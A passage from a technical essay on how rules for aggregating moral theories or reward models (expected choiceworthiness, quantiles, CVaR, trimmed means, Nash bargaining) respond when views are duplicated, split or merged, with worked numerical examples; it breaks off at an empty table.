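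Interpolation gives up the protection that credence weighting provides, because its result depends on the number of entries as well as their shares, so it fails the test of depending on W alone. For example, if α = 0.1, duplicating every model leaves each view with exactly a fifth of the weight but changes which answer wins. With five models, the position is 0.4 and the frank answer's quantile is 5.4, above the guarded answer's 4. With ten, the position is 0.9, between two scores of 3, so the frank answer's quantile is 3 and the guarded answer wins. By the definition used in the proof, the frank answer's quantile is 3 in both cases.

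According to SciPy's documentation, only two of its quantile methods depend solely on relative proportions. One is inverted_cdf, the definition used here. The other, averaged_inverted_cdf, differs only when W equals α exactly at some score, where it averages that score and the next one up. In the example with 25 objectors among 100 models, it gives 6 instead of 3, and adding one more copy of an objector lowers it to 3.

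These libraries make credence weights hard to use. PyTorch's function has no argument for weights, so every model counts equally unless the developer writes something else. NumPy has accepted weights since version 2.0.0, but only for inverted_cdf. Berg explained in *Merging very limited weights support for quantiles/percentiles* that weights can mean several things, such as repeated observations or corrections for a biased sample, and that there was very little literature on combining them with interpolation. SciPy accepts weights for most of its methods but treats them as repetition counts, so under linear interpolation, giving every model a weight of 2 instead of 1 has the same effect as duplicating the whole list. Credences are fractions, and according to SciPy's documentation, weights other than whole numbers may have no valid statistical interpretation.

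CVaR avoids this problem if the developer computes it properly. Acerbi and Tasche prove that it depends only on the distribution and the level, whichever definition of the quantile one uses. Shortcuts can bring the problem back. Averaging every score at or below the quantile gives the frank answer 7.8 when D appears once and 3 when it appears twice, a bigger drop than in the quantile-free average or the true CVaR. Averaging the worst αn models, with αn rounded up to a whole number, gives 6 for the five-model list and 5 when every model appears twice. This second shortcut fails even when the shares don't change, because it counts the last model in full.

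### Trimming away the extremes

Rules that ignore extreme scores might seem a natural compromise between an average and a minimum. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) propose two such rules in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* to address fanaticism, in which a theory with very low credence determines the decision because it assigns enormous stakes.

In their example, a firefighting robot can attend to only one of two rooms in a burning building. There is a 50% chance that four residents are still in the left room, and a person has collapsed in the right room. The robot's utilitarian theory has credence 0.99 and rates the left room −1 and the right room −2. Its deontological theory has credence 0.01 and rates them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so under MEC the robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence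 in the theory that favours going left.

The first alternative chooses the action with the highest weighted median. The median is the score with at most half the credence below it and at most half above it, or the midpoint if two scores qualify. The second uses a trimmed mean with a parameter k below 0.5. It drops whole theories, starting from the lowest score, as long as their combined credence is no more than k. It does the same from the top and averages what remains. With k = 0.1, the robot drops deontology for both rooms, compares −1 with −2 and goes left, as it does under the median.

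Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions one starts with, someone can add theories with total credence of at most k that then determine the entire ranking against the verdict of the rest. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is Pascalian. They prove four results:

- MEC is Pascalian. The proof adds a theory with credence c whose scores for the actions are multiples of M/c, so that c cancels in the average. If M is large enough, the new theory outweighs all the others.
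- Maximizing the minimum is Pascalian as well, because someone can add a theory that scores every action below all existing scores.
- The k-trimmed mean isn't fanatical for theories with total credence up to k, but it is for any larger amount.
- The median isn't fanatical at all, since a theory with more than half the credence always determines it.

CVaR is Pascalian at every α, because a theory with tiny credence but immensely negative scores still contributes to the average of the tail. Theories with immensely positive scores don't have this effect when the other theories fill the tail. For α up to 0.5, a set of theories can control the lower quantile once its total credence reaches α, but not below that, which is the same threshold as in the copying formula. If each model gets equal weight, a view that starts below this threshold can reach it by appearing more often.

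Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median's resistance has a drawback. Once one theory has more than half the credence, the others don't affect the median, however high the stakes are according to them. They therefore suggest moderate trimming as the likely compromise.

Copies create a further difficulty that these theorems do not address. The median depends only on W, so it can't change when a theory is split into copies that share its credence. The trimmed mean can change, because it drops whole theories, and whether a theory is small enough to drop depends on how finely it has been divided.

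Suppose k = 0.1, and an action gets −10 from a theory with credence 0.15 and 5 from one with credence 0.85. Both credences exceed 0.1, so the rule drops nothing and gives 0.15 × (−10) + 0.85 × 5 = 2.75. Now split the first theory into two exact copies with credence 0.075 each. One copy fits within the limit of 0.1, so the rule drops it, but dropping both would go over it. The published formula then gives 0.075 × (−10) + 0.85 × 5 = 3.5.

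That formula sets the dropped credence to zero without scaling up the rest. The firefighting example gives the left room −1 rather than −0.99, which implies that the remaining credences should be scaled to add up to 1. Doing so gives 3.5/0.925 = 3.78, which doesn't solve the problem. An alternative that scores 3 on every theory wins before the split and loses after it, even though no one has changed their credence in any moral claim.

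Dividing a theory more finely tends to reduce its influence. If someone instead splits the theory with credence 0.85 into ten equal copies, the rule drops one copy from the top, and the scaled result falls from 2.75 to 2.54. This resembles Sophie's case, but the opposite happens when each model gets equal weight.

The repair is to drop exactly k of the credence from each end, taking part of a theory where necessary, just as CVaR counts part of a model. In the example, this removes 0.1 of the 0.15 at −10 and 0.1 of the 0.85 at 5. The remaining average is

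(0.05 × (−10) + 0.75 × 5) / 0.8 = 3.25 / 0.8 = 4.06.

The result is the average of the quantiles at levels from k to 1 − k, so it depends only on W, and splitting either theory into exact copies leaves it at 4.06. Fractional trimming also prevents a theory's influence from jumping at the limit. Under the published rule, a theory with credence 0.10 at the bottom of the list has no influence, while one with 0.11 keeps all of its weight. With fractional trimming, the second theory keeps a weight of only 0.01.

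### A bargaining rule that ignores copies

A rule can give extra attention to low scores without being a tail rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and adapt a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. The negotiation has a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Each theory's gain from an option is the option's score minus the theory's score for the disagreement point. The rule raises each gain to the power of the theory's credence, multiplies the results and chooses the option with the largest product:

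Π (sᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the credence of theory i, and dᵢ is its score for the disagreement point.

Splitting a theory into exact copies makes no difference if the disagreement point stays the same. If a theory's gain is x and someone splits its credence into a and b, the two copies contribute x^a × x^b, which equals x^(a+b), the contribution of the original. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence and count it as an advantage over My Favourite Theory. The main candidates they consider for the disagreement point do stay the same when a theory splits. One is a lottery, weighted by credence, that picks the theory whose favourite option prevails. The copies would together have the original's chance of winning, and either would choose the same option as the original.

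In the five-view example, suppose giving no answer is the disagreement point and scores 0 on every view. The frank answer's product is 3^0.2 × 9^0.8 = 7.22, slightly below its average of 7.8, and the guarded answer's product is 4. The logarithm of the product is the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, which is why low scores count for more. Under equal weight per model, the guarded answer wins once D appears 12 times. Under the average, D must appear 21 times, and under the tail rules at α = 0.25, far fewer than 12.

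The proof depends on the exponents. Nash's original, symmetric version leaves them out and so gives every entry on the list equal weight. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses this version. It accounts for credence through the disagreement point instead, where each theory starts with a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence. The choice of version matters for copies, although Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe it as unimportant for their purposes.

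In one of their illustrations, option A gives each of two parties a gain of 4, while option B gives them gains of 2 and 6. The symmetric product favours A by 16 to 12. If the second party is a moral theory and an exact copy of it joins as a third party, the products become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and 2 × 6 × 6 = 72, and B wins. Sharing the theory's resources between the copies doesn't change this result, because the disagreement point and the gains stay the same. With exponents of 0.5 for the first theory and 0.25 for each copy, A would still win, by 4 to 3.46.

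Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of MEC to the bargaining rule, even though the bargaining rule is safe from copies, partly because its results depend on how one groups choices. In their example, Jenny is evenly split between two theories and faces two decisions: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund the homeless or efforts to prevent human extinction. Each theory places high stakes on a different decision. If Jenny treats the decisions as one package, the rule follows each theory on the decision where its stakes are highest. If she takes them separately, the rule requires a coin flip for each. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider every plan she is capable of deciding on now, which would include the package.

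The following table compares the rules under the two weighting practices. It uses α = 0.25 for the quantile and CVaR, k = 0.1 for the trimmed means, and a disagreement point of 0 for the products. The last column shows how many times D must appear for the guarded answer to win.

| Rule | Copies share the view's credence | Equal weight per model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (MEC) | No change | 21 |
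| Minimum | No change | 1 (copies have no effect) |
| Lower quantile | No change | 2 |
| Quantile with linear interpolation | Can change | 3 |
| CVaR | No change | 2 |
| Weighted median | No change | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping whole theories | Can change | 16 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping fractions | No change | 14 |
| Nash product with credences as exponents | No change | 12 |
| Symmetric Nash product | Can change | 12 |

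## Near-duplicates and merged principles: what can be proved

Unlike exact copies, near-duplicates and mergers can change the scores on the list. Near-duplicates spread a view's scores around the original, while merging by weighted average replaces several scores with their mean. A credence-weighted average does not depend on spread, so neither operation changes it as long as the mean stays the same. Spread does affect tail rules, and we can prove how much and in which direction.

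### How far near-duplicates can move a result

Suppose a view has credence p and its reward model gives an answer the score s. A developer replaces that model with several versions whose weights add up to p and whose scores for the answer all lie within δ of s.

Suppose the developer first splits the original into exact copies with the weights the versions will have, which doesn't change the result, and then changes each copy's score to that of its version. No score moves by more than δ, so each new score lies between the old score minus δ and the old score plus δ. Under all four rules, raising a score never lowers the result, and adding a constant to every score adds that constant to the result. The new result must therefore lie within δ of the old one. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) uses the same argument to prove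 a lemma about financial risk.

For CVaR there is a tighter limit when the view's credence is small. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove that CVaR is the solution to a simple optimization problem. They work with losses, but in terms of scores their formula becomes

CVaR = the maximum over z of [ z − (1/α) × Σ wᵢ × max(0, z − sᵢ) ].

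The sum is the weighted shortfall of the scores below z, and the lower quantile is one value of z that gives the maximum. For the frank answer at α = 0.25, setting z = 9 gives 9 − (0.2 × 6)/0.25 = 4.2, as before. Moving scores with total weight p by at most δ changes the weighted shortfall by at most pδ for any z, so the maximum changes by at most pδ/α. Given the previous limit as well, CVaR changes by at most δ times the smaller of 1 and p/α. The weighted average changes by at most pδ.

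As with changes in weight, two answers keep their ranking if their scores are far enough apart, which here means by more than twice the limit. The margins below are for splitting one view with weight 0.2 in the five-view example.

| Rule (α = 0.25) | Limit on the change | Gap between the answers | Ranking is safe if δ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.2δ | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| CVaR | 0.8δ | 0.2 | 0.125 |
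| Lower quantile | δ | 5 | 2.5 |
| Minimum | δ | 1 | 0.5 |

The margins are conservative. The CVaR ranking holds until δ reaches 0.25, because the guarded answer's CVaR can't rise above 4 when only one of its five equal scores rises. At δ = 0.25, the frank answer's CVaR could fall to 4 if every version of D scored it 2.75.

Near-duplicates that share a view's credence can move the quantile much less than copies that each get full weight. When they share the credence, the view's total weight stays the same and only the scores change slightly, which can move the quantile only by a small amount. Full-weight copies change the weights, and even a tiny change in the weights can make the quantile jump by the whole range of the scores.

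### Why the minimum drifts downwards

The bound of δ holds for any number of versions, but δ itself may grow with that number. If each version has some random error, the largest error is likely to increase as versions are added.

Suppose the list contains only one view, and each version's score equals the view's true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero. The next table gives the expected result minus the true score, in standard deviations of the noise.

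| Versions | Minimum | Lower quantile, α = 0.25 | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −1.16 | −0.50 | −1.03 |
| 10 | −1.54 | −0.66 | −1.15 |
| 100 | −2.51 | −0.69 | −1.26 |
| Limit | none | −0.67 | −1.27 |

The minimum keeps falling as versions are added, but slowly, because the expected drop with n versions is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The quantile and CVaR level off because a quarter of the weight always contains about a quarter of the versions, however many there are.

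When other views are present, CVaR may not drift. If D's versions give the frank answer scores scattered around 3, all well below 9, the worst quarter of the weight includes every version. Their errors then average out, so the expected CVaR stays at 4.2 and adding versions makes the result more reliable.

The drift can change which answer the minimum selects, even when every version is right on average. If one answer's lowest score is 5, from D, and another's is 4.5, from C, and both score much higher on everything else, the first answer should win. But if D's versions have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first answer's expected minimum is 4.72 with two versions and 4.42 with five, which is below the second answer's 4.5. D gains this influence only because someone wrote more prompts for it. If D gave both answers their lowest score, both expected minimums would fall equally, so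 the gap between them would not change.

Shared errors weaken this effect. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, each error consists of a part common to all versions and an individual part whose standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. Only the individual part contributes to the drift. At ρ = 0.9, ten versions lower the expected minimum by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for independent errors. Two prompts run on the same language model probably share much of their error, so the drift may be modest in practice, but averaging over more versions won't remove the shared part.

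Giving each model equal weight adds a second effect, because splitting a view into several versions also increases its total weight. Suppose D has two versions that score the frank answer 2.5 and 3.5. If they share D's weight of 0.2, the frank answer's CVaR remains 4.2. If all six models have weight 1/6, it falls to (2.5/6 + 3.5/12)/0.25 = 2.83, and the guarded answer wins. Most of this fall comes from the extra weight, since two exact copies scoring 3 would lower the CVaR to 3. The difference between the two versions' scores accounts for the remaining 0.17.

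### Merging by weighted average

In the reverse operation, a developer replaces a group of models with one model that has their combined weight and the weighted average of their scores. The overall average can't change, because the merged model contributes what the group contributed. The minimum can't fall, because a group's average is at least as high as its lowest score.

CVaR can't fall either, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which writes CVaR as a maximum over z, gives a short proof. For any z, the shortfall of a group's average score below z is never larger than the average of the group's shortfalls, because high scores can make up for low ones. For example, if D scores 3 and V scores 9, their shortfalls below z = 5 are 2 and 0, which average 1, while the merged score of 6 has no shortfall. Merging therefore can't lower the expression inside the maximum at any z, so it can't lower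 the maximum.

The result is a special case of a much broader one. Rahsepar and Xanthos (2020), in *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures*, study risk measures that never increase when a position is averaged within the cells of a partition. They show that a risk measure has this property if it depends only on the position's distribution, meets a mild continuity condition and is quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two positions is never riskier than the riskier of the two.

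Their proof uses rearrangement, which D and V illustrate. Swapping the two models' scores for the frank answer doesn't change W, so both versions of the list are equally risky. The average of the two lists is the merged list, with 6 in both places. Under a quasiconvex measure, this average can't be riskier than the two lists. The same idea applies to groups with unequal weights, but the proof then requires many small pieces and many rearrangements.

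CVaR qualifies because it is coherent, a stronger property that Rockafellar and Uryasev prove for lists with discrete weights. The quantile fails in this example because, at α = 0.25, it is 9 for both the original and swapped lists but 6 for their average.

Merging D with more and more of the other views has the following effects on the frank answer.

| Views merged with D | Merged score | Average | CVaR, α = 0.25 | Lower quantile, α = 0.25 |
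|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 9 |
| V | 6 | 7.8 | 6 | 6 |
| V, C | 7 | 7.8 | 7 | 7 |
| V, C, K | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| V, C, K, U | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The CVaR climbs from 4.2 to the overall average. With everything in one group, a tail rule is just MEC.

Merging D and V can raise, lower or preserve the frank answer's quantile, depending on the level α. The quantile rises from 3 to 6 when α is 0.2 or less, falls from 9 to 6 when α is above 0.2 and at most 0.4, and stays at 9 when α is higher. If the guarded answer had scored 7 on every view, then at α = 0.25 the frank answer would have won on the quantile by 9 to 7 before the merger and lost by 6 to 7 after it.

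Merging D and V can also reverse the CVaR ranking. At α = 0.2, the guarded answer ranks higher before the merge, with a CVaR of 4 against the frank answer's 3. After the merge, the frank answer's CVaR is 6, so it ranks higher. Once α reaches 0.4, however, the tail contains all of D and V, so merging them does not change the CVaR.

Splitting a view into near-duplicates is the reverse of merging them, so the theorem also completes the earlier result about δ. If the versions' weighted average equals the original score, splitting the view cannot raise the CVaR and can lower it by at most δ times the smaller of 1 and p/α.

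All of this assumes that the merged entry keeps the group's combined weight. If each model instead gets equal weight, merging can lower the CVaR even when the merged views agree completely. For example, V and C both give the frank answer a 9 and the guarded answer a 4. If one model replaces them and the four remaining models each have weight 1/4, D alone makes up the worst quarter. The frank answer's CVaR then falls from 4.2 to 3, and the guarded answer wins.

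The theorem also assumes that the merged score is the weighted average. If the developer instead builds a new model from a broader principle, and its scores stay within δ of the weighted average, the earlier limit applies to the difference, so merging can lower the CVaR by at most δ.

### Merging by a tail rule

A cautious developer who chose a tail rule to avoid averaging might object to averaging inside the group, and could use CVaR at both stages instead. D and V each have half the weight within the pair, so the worst quarter of the pair consists entirely of D, and the merged score is 3. This entry has weight 0.4, which more than fills the worst quarter of the overall list. The frank answer's CVaR is therefore 3, compared with 4.2 without merging and 6 with averaging, so the guarded answer wins. Using the lower quantile at both stages also gives 3, although the quantile of the original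 list was 9. Nesting a tail rule makes it stricter here because D's low score becomes the score for the whole pair and then carries the pair's full weight.

Choosing a different merged score would not solve the problem. Kupper and Schachermayer proved a theorem about risk that resolves over infinitely many stages, and Beiglböck and colleagues prove a version that needs only two. The uncertainty left at the second stage corresponds to the disagreement within a group. The theorem applies to an overall measure that depends only on the distribution, respects the two properties behind the limit of δ, and registers any loss that has positive probability. If summarizing the second-stage uncertainty and then applying the measure to the summaries always gives the same result as applying the measure directly, the measure must belong to the entropic family, whose cautious members run from the average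 to the worst case. CVaR is outside this family for any α strictly between 0 and 1, so no method of summarizing a group that respects the same two properties can preserve the CVaR in every case.

For scores, a cautious entropic rule with parameter γ > 0 is

−(1/γ) × ln( Σ wᵢ × exp(−γsᵢ) ).

With γ = 1, the frank answer gets 4.60. Applying the rule to D and V first gives the pair 3.69, and applying it again to the pair and the other three views also gives 4.60. The Nash product with credences as exponents is also unaffected by grouping, because a weighted geometric mean of geometric means is the overall geometric mean. The theorem does not cover it because adding a constant to every gain does not add that constant to the product.

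A different weakness of the entropic rule is that its ranking depends on the unit of measurement. Doubling every score gives the frank answer 7.61 and the guarded answer 8, which reverses the ranking. Doubling never reverses a CVaR ranking because it doubles every CVaR result. Beiglböck and colleagues show that the average and the worst case are the only coherent members of the entropic family. Coherence requires results to scale with the scores. In finance the unit is a currency, but if the unit of choiceworthiness is arbitrary, it is hard to see what would justify one value of γ over another.

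Beiglböck and colleagues think the theorem's main condition is often too strong for finance. Two payoffs can have the same distribution even though one becomes known early and the other stays uncertain to the end, and they see good reason for a measure to treat the two differently. They define a weaker condition that many nested rules satisfy, including nested CVaR. Someone could defend nested rules for moral views in the same way, but would have to explain what the groups represent. It isn't obvious that the headings in a list of ethical principles are facts about the world, as the order in which financial information arrives is.

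### Which disagreements count as risk

If a developer averages scores within groups and applies a tail rule between them, whoever draws the groups decides which moral disagreements call for caution. When D and V are listed separately, the tail rule gives weight to D's low score of 3 for the frank answer. When they are merged under a heading such as "duty and character", averaging offsets that 3 with V's 9. At α = 0.2, CVaR selects a different answer for each list, even though the credences and scores are the same.

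This happens on every list, because nearly every entry already stands for a group. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) say that the "theories" in their framework may be complete theories, partially specified ones, or single considerations such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. This flexibility is harmless for MEC if a partial theory's score is the weighted average of the scores of the complete theories it covers. But the result of a tail rule can depend on how much disagreement that averaging has removed, which the framework leaves open.

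Theories may also average over factual uncertainty. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes a form of consequentialism on which an act's choiceworthiness is its expected moral value. If an act might save a hundred people or nobody, this theory assigns it a single number, so a tail rule applied to theories ignores the spread of possible outcomes. The resulting decision-maker is neutral about factual risk and cautious about moral risk. That combination may be defensible, but it needs a separate argument.

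### The case for caution across moral theories

Defenders of moral hedging often appeal to recklessness, but their examples don't always support risk aversion. Susan's choice between a human patient and a chimpanzee, from the objection to My Favourite Option, is a good test because MacAskill and Ord give the welfare numbers. She can give the whole drug to Anne, the human, for welfare of 50 for Anne and 0 for the chimpanzee. She can also split it, for 49 each, or give it all to the chimpanzee, for 0 for Anne and 100 for the chimpanzee. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all.

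| Option | Total if chimpanzees don't count | Total if they count fully | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 | 49 |
| Chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The split already ranks first under MEC, so choosing it requires no risk aversion. Giving everything to Anne ranks first under the minimum and under CVaR at any α up to 0.5, even though it is extremely wrong if chimpanzees count. The split ranks first under these tail rules only if Susan measures each option by how far it falls short of the best one available. Its shortfalls are then 1 and 2, while each of the other options has a shortfall of 50 on one theory. The cautious choice under a tail rule therefore depends on where each theory's scale starts.

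A better case for risk aversion compares two acts with the same average value. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao quotes an example from the philosopher Rosenthal in which one act might be extremely choiceworthy or morally horrific, while another might be mildly good or mildly bad. MEC can rate the two as equal, but Rosenthal thinks that risking a moral catastrophe is sometimes too reckless. Many people will share this intuition, and it does conflict with MEC.

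Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility formalizes this attitude. As *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains, it adds a risk function r to the usual probabilities and utilities. Applied to moral theories, an answer's value is its lowest score plus each improvement above it, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. The frank answer has a lowest score of 3 and a probability of 0.8 of scoring 6 points more, so its value is 3 + 6 × r(0.8).

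All four rules fit this form. The weighted average uses r(p) = p and gives 7.8. For CVaR, r is zero up to p = 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. At α = 0.25, r(0.8) = 0.2 and the value is 4.2. For the minimum, r is zero until p reaches 1, and for the quantile it jumps from 0 to 1 just above p = 1 − α. A gentler function such as r(p) = p² gives 6.84. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) examine a closely related class of rules as alternatives to the expectation in machine learning.

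In Buchak's framework, the result still depends on grouping. With r(p) = p², merging D and V by averaging raises the frank answer's score from 6.84 to 6 + 3 × 0.36 = 7.08. With other risk functions, merging can lower the score. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) shows that two notions of risk aversion, which coincide in expected utility theory, differ when weights depend on rank. Under the weak notion, a person never prefers a gamble to its average for certain, so merging the whole list can't lower the result. Under the strong notion, they never prefer the more spread-out of two gambles with the same average, so no partial merger can lower it either. If r(0.8) = 0.8, r(0.6) = 0.3 and r(p) is never above p, the weak notion is satisfied, but merging D and V lowers the frank answer's score from 7.8 to 6.9.

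### The case against it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that risk aversion of this "global" kind typically violates the sure-thing principle. For moral theories, the principle implies that a theory that rates two answers equally should not affect the choice between them. CVaR breaks this rule in the five-view example. If contractualism (K) gives both answers a 9, the frank answer wins at α = 0.25 by 4.2 to 4. If K gives both a 0, it takes up most of the tail, and the guarded answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Defenders of rank-weighted rules accept such results because they think the worst possibility affects how much the others matter. Still, it is odd that the choice depends on a theory that rates both answers equally.

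Zhao's objection to risk aversion concerns long series of decisions. In one example, a risky treatment has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves no one, while a safe treatment saves exactly 400. Many people prefer the safe treatment for a single outbreak. Over 100 independent outbreaks, there is only about a 2.8% chance that always choosing the risky treatment fails to save more people in total than always choosing the safe one. Zhao refines this argument to cover different decisions over a lifetime and concludes that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people should maximize expected moral value each time.

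Zhao explicitly leaves moral uncertainty aside, and the argument does not carry over to it directly. Outbreaks turn out well or badly independently of one another, but if deontology is true, it is true in every decision. Repetition therefore does not reduce the risk for someone who always takes the option that is wrong under deontology. With 50% credence in deontology, they still have a 50% chance of having acted wrongly every time.

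The argument regains much of its force when different theories object on different occasions. Suppose a system answers five questions, and the guarded and frank answers to each have the same scores as before, but a different view objects to the frank answer each time. The minimum selects the guarded answer to every question, and so does CVaR at α = 0.2. Across the five questions, every view gives the guarded answers a total of 20 and the frank ones 3 + 4 × 9 = 39. Applying the rule question by question therefore produces answers that all five views consider much worse. If D objected every time, it would give the guarded answers 20 and the frank ones 15, and the reason for caution would remain. Applying the tail rule to whole policies would avoid the unanimous loss, but reward models normally score single answers.

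Steele (2023), in *Reasons and caution in moral deliberation*, argues that risk aversion isn't a convincing moral reason in any of its ordinary forms, and proposes an account of caution based on an aspirational benchmark that changes how gains and losses compare. Susan's case suggests why a benchmark could matter, since the tail rules favoured the split only after she measured from the best available option. *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) presents a counterexample to a wide family of rules for moral uncertainty, and attributes the problem to the assumption that comparisons of value between theories are meaningful. If this diagnosis is right, CVaR and MEC both fail, because both depend on such comparisons.

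Ordinary moral judgments give little support to risk aversion. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people whether they would be morally required to take a sure option, required to take a gamble with the same expected number of survivors, or permitted to take either. Requiring the sure option was the least popular response for both benefits and harms. The evidence is weak, because only 201 of 400 participants gave usable responses and a test could not rule out that the three responses were equally common. It also concerns uncertainty about how many people will survive, not about which moral theory is correct.

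Of these arguments, the five-question case is the most serious for an AI system.

### Is any grouping privileged?

Someone who accepts a tail rule still needs to know what to apply it to. The groupings proposed for My Favourite Theory don't help, because Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion depends only on what theories prescribe, and grouping by comparability would put all theories that share a common scale into one group.

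The best candidate is the finest grouping, in which every entry is a fully specified theory, because no moral disagreement is then averaged away before the tail rule is applied. Rahsepar and Xanthos's results imply that, for measures such as CVaR, averaging within any finite set of groups never gives a higher risk than the full distribution. In terms of scores, this means that no such grouping gives a lower CVaR than the fully specified theories do, and that a grouping's CVaR approaches theirs as its averages get closer to the full set of scores. So if a short list of broad views uses true averages as scores and weights that follow credence, its CVaR is either exactly right or too high.

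The finest grouping is not practical for every tail rule. Under the minimum, the most extreme version of any theory with positive credence would determine the result. CVaR approaches a stable value as the grouping gets finer, provided scores are bounded. But nobody has credences in thousands of fully specified theories, so a developer would have to stop refining the list somewhere.

Developers also have a reason not to split every principle that can be split. Two models may differ because they represent different moral views or because one misrepresents a view they share, and their scores alone don't show which. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce measurement error, but it hides moral disagreement. Suppose two prompts for deontology, with weight 0.1 each, score the frank answer 1 and 5. If the difference is noise, the developer should average the scores, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3. If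 the prompts express a strict and a moderate form of deontology, the developer should keep them separate, and the CVaR is 1.

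## When expected choiceworthiness also depends on how theories are counted

Splitting or merging views can change which option a tail rule selects, even if every credence and every average score stays the same. MacAskill and Ord, who raise the counting objection against My Favourite Theory, recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) instead. MEC is immune to splitting and merging only under three conditions, which a developer with a set of reward models may not be able to meet.

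### Why the average ignores the count

The immunity follows from the law of total expectation. Suppose a theory has credence p and comes in several versions with credences p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to p. If the theory's score for an option is the average of its versions' scores, weighted by their credences, then

p × s = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

The left side is the theory's contribution to the expected choiceworthiness when it is counted as a single entry, and the right side is the total contribution of its versions when they are counted separately. For example, if an answer scores 9 and 5 under two versions of utilitarianism with credences of 0.15 and 0.05, the versions contribute 1.35 + 0.25 = 1.6. The merged theory has a credence of 0.2 and gives the answer a score of 8, so it also contributes 1.6.

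This equality needs the following:

- **A common scale.** The versions' scores must be in the same units as each other and as the other theories' scores, before and after the change.
- **Shared credence.** When someone splits a theory, the versions must divide its credence between them.
- **Averaging on merging.** The merged score must be the credence-weighted average. A simple average of 9 and 5 is 7, which would contribute only 1.4.

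Philosophers can make the last condition true by definition. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take as basic complete theories, which score every option in every possible choice. The score of a narrower claim, such as "eating meat is permissible", is then the average over the complete theories on which the claim is true. The score from a reward model built from a broad prompt is not guaranteed to equal such an average.

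### Without a common scale

The first condition is the hardest to meet. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Ecoffet and Lehman wrote two versions of the same deontological theory, one scoring −1 for diverting a runaway trolley and the other −10. Both versions rank the acts identically, but MEC often produced different verdicts depending on which version was combined with utilitarianism.

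Even similar theories can be hard to compare. MacAskill and colleagues consider utilitarianism and a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its length. Assuming that the two theories agree on the value of saving a life cannot put them on a common scale, because the exchange rate would differ from life to life. Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years. For a 16-year-old, the benefit is √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit would be worth 9 utilitarian units. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian benefit is only √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so the rate would be about 17.

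MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting for theories whose scores cannot be compared. For each theory, they subtract the mean score across the options from each score and divide by the standard deviation, so that every theory has the same spread. They then apply MEC to the rescaled scores. This is meant to give theories "equal say", so that a theory's influence depends on one's credence in it and not on the arbitrary size of its numbers.

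Ted Lockhart earlier suggested equalizing the range across theories, where a theory's range is the gap between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that put every option into one of two categories. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved. If the ranges are equal across all possible choices, a lie is as bad on the first theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the second. The person then must not lie to a murderer, even to save their family.

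One argument for equalizing variance is geometric. It represents each theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for the options. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence, and another theory's distance from the nearest such point is proportional to its standard deviation. A second argument is that only equal variances ensure that a small increase in a theory's credence improves the decision, by that theory's own standards, by the same amount for every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that other definitions of distance or voting power would support other measures of spread, so their preference for variance is tentative.

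Replacing a theory with exact copies that split its credence does not change expected choiceworthiness here. Each copy has the same spread as the original and receives the same rescaled scores, so together the copies contribute the same total.

### Merging theories that partly disagree

Merging is different, because averaging theories that disagree reduces the spread and rescaling then restores it. Suppose two versions have equal credence, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (1 + 1 + 2ρ)/4 = (1 + ρ)/2. To bring the merged theory back to a standard deviation of 1, one has to multiply its scores by

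√(2/(1 + ρ)).

This factor is 1 for exact copies and greater than 1 for any other pair. In the next example, two versions of a theory have credence 0.3 each, a rival has 0.4, and all three already have equal spread.

| Option | Version 1 | Version 2 | Rival | Result, counted separately | Result, merged and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
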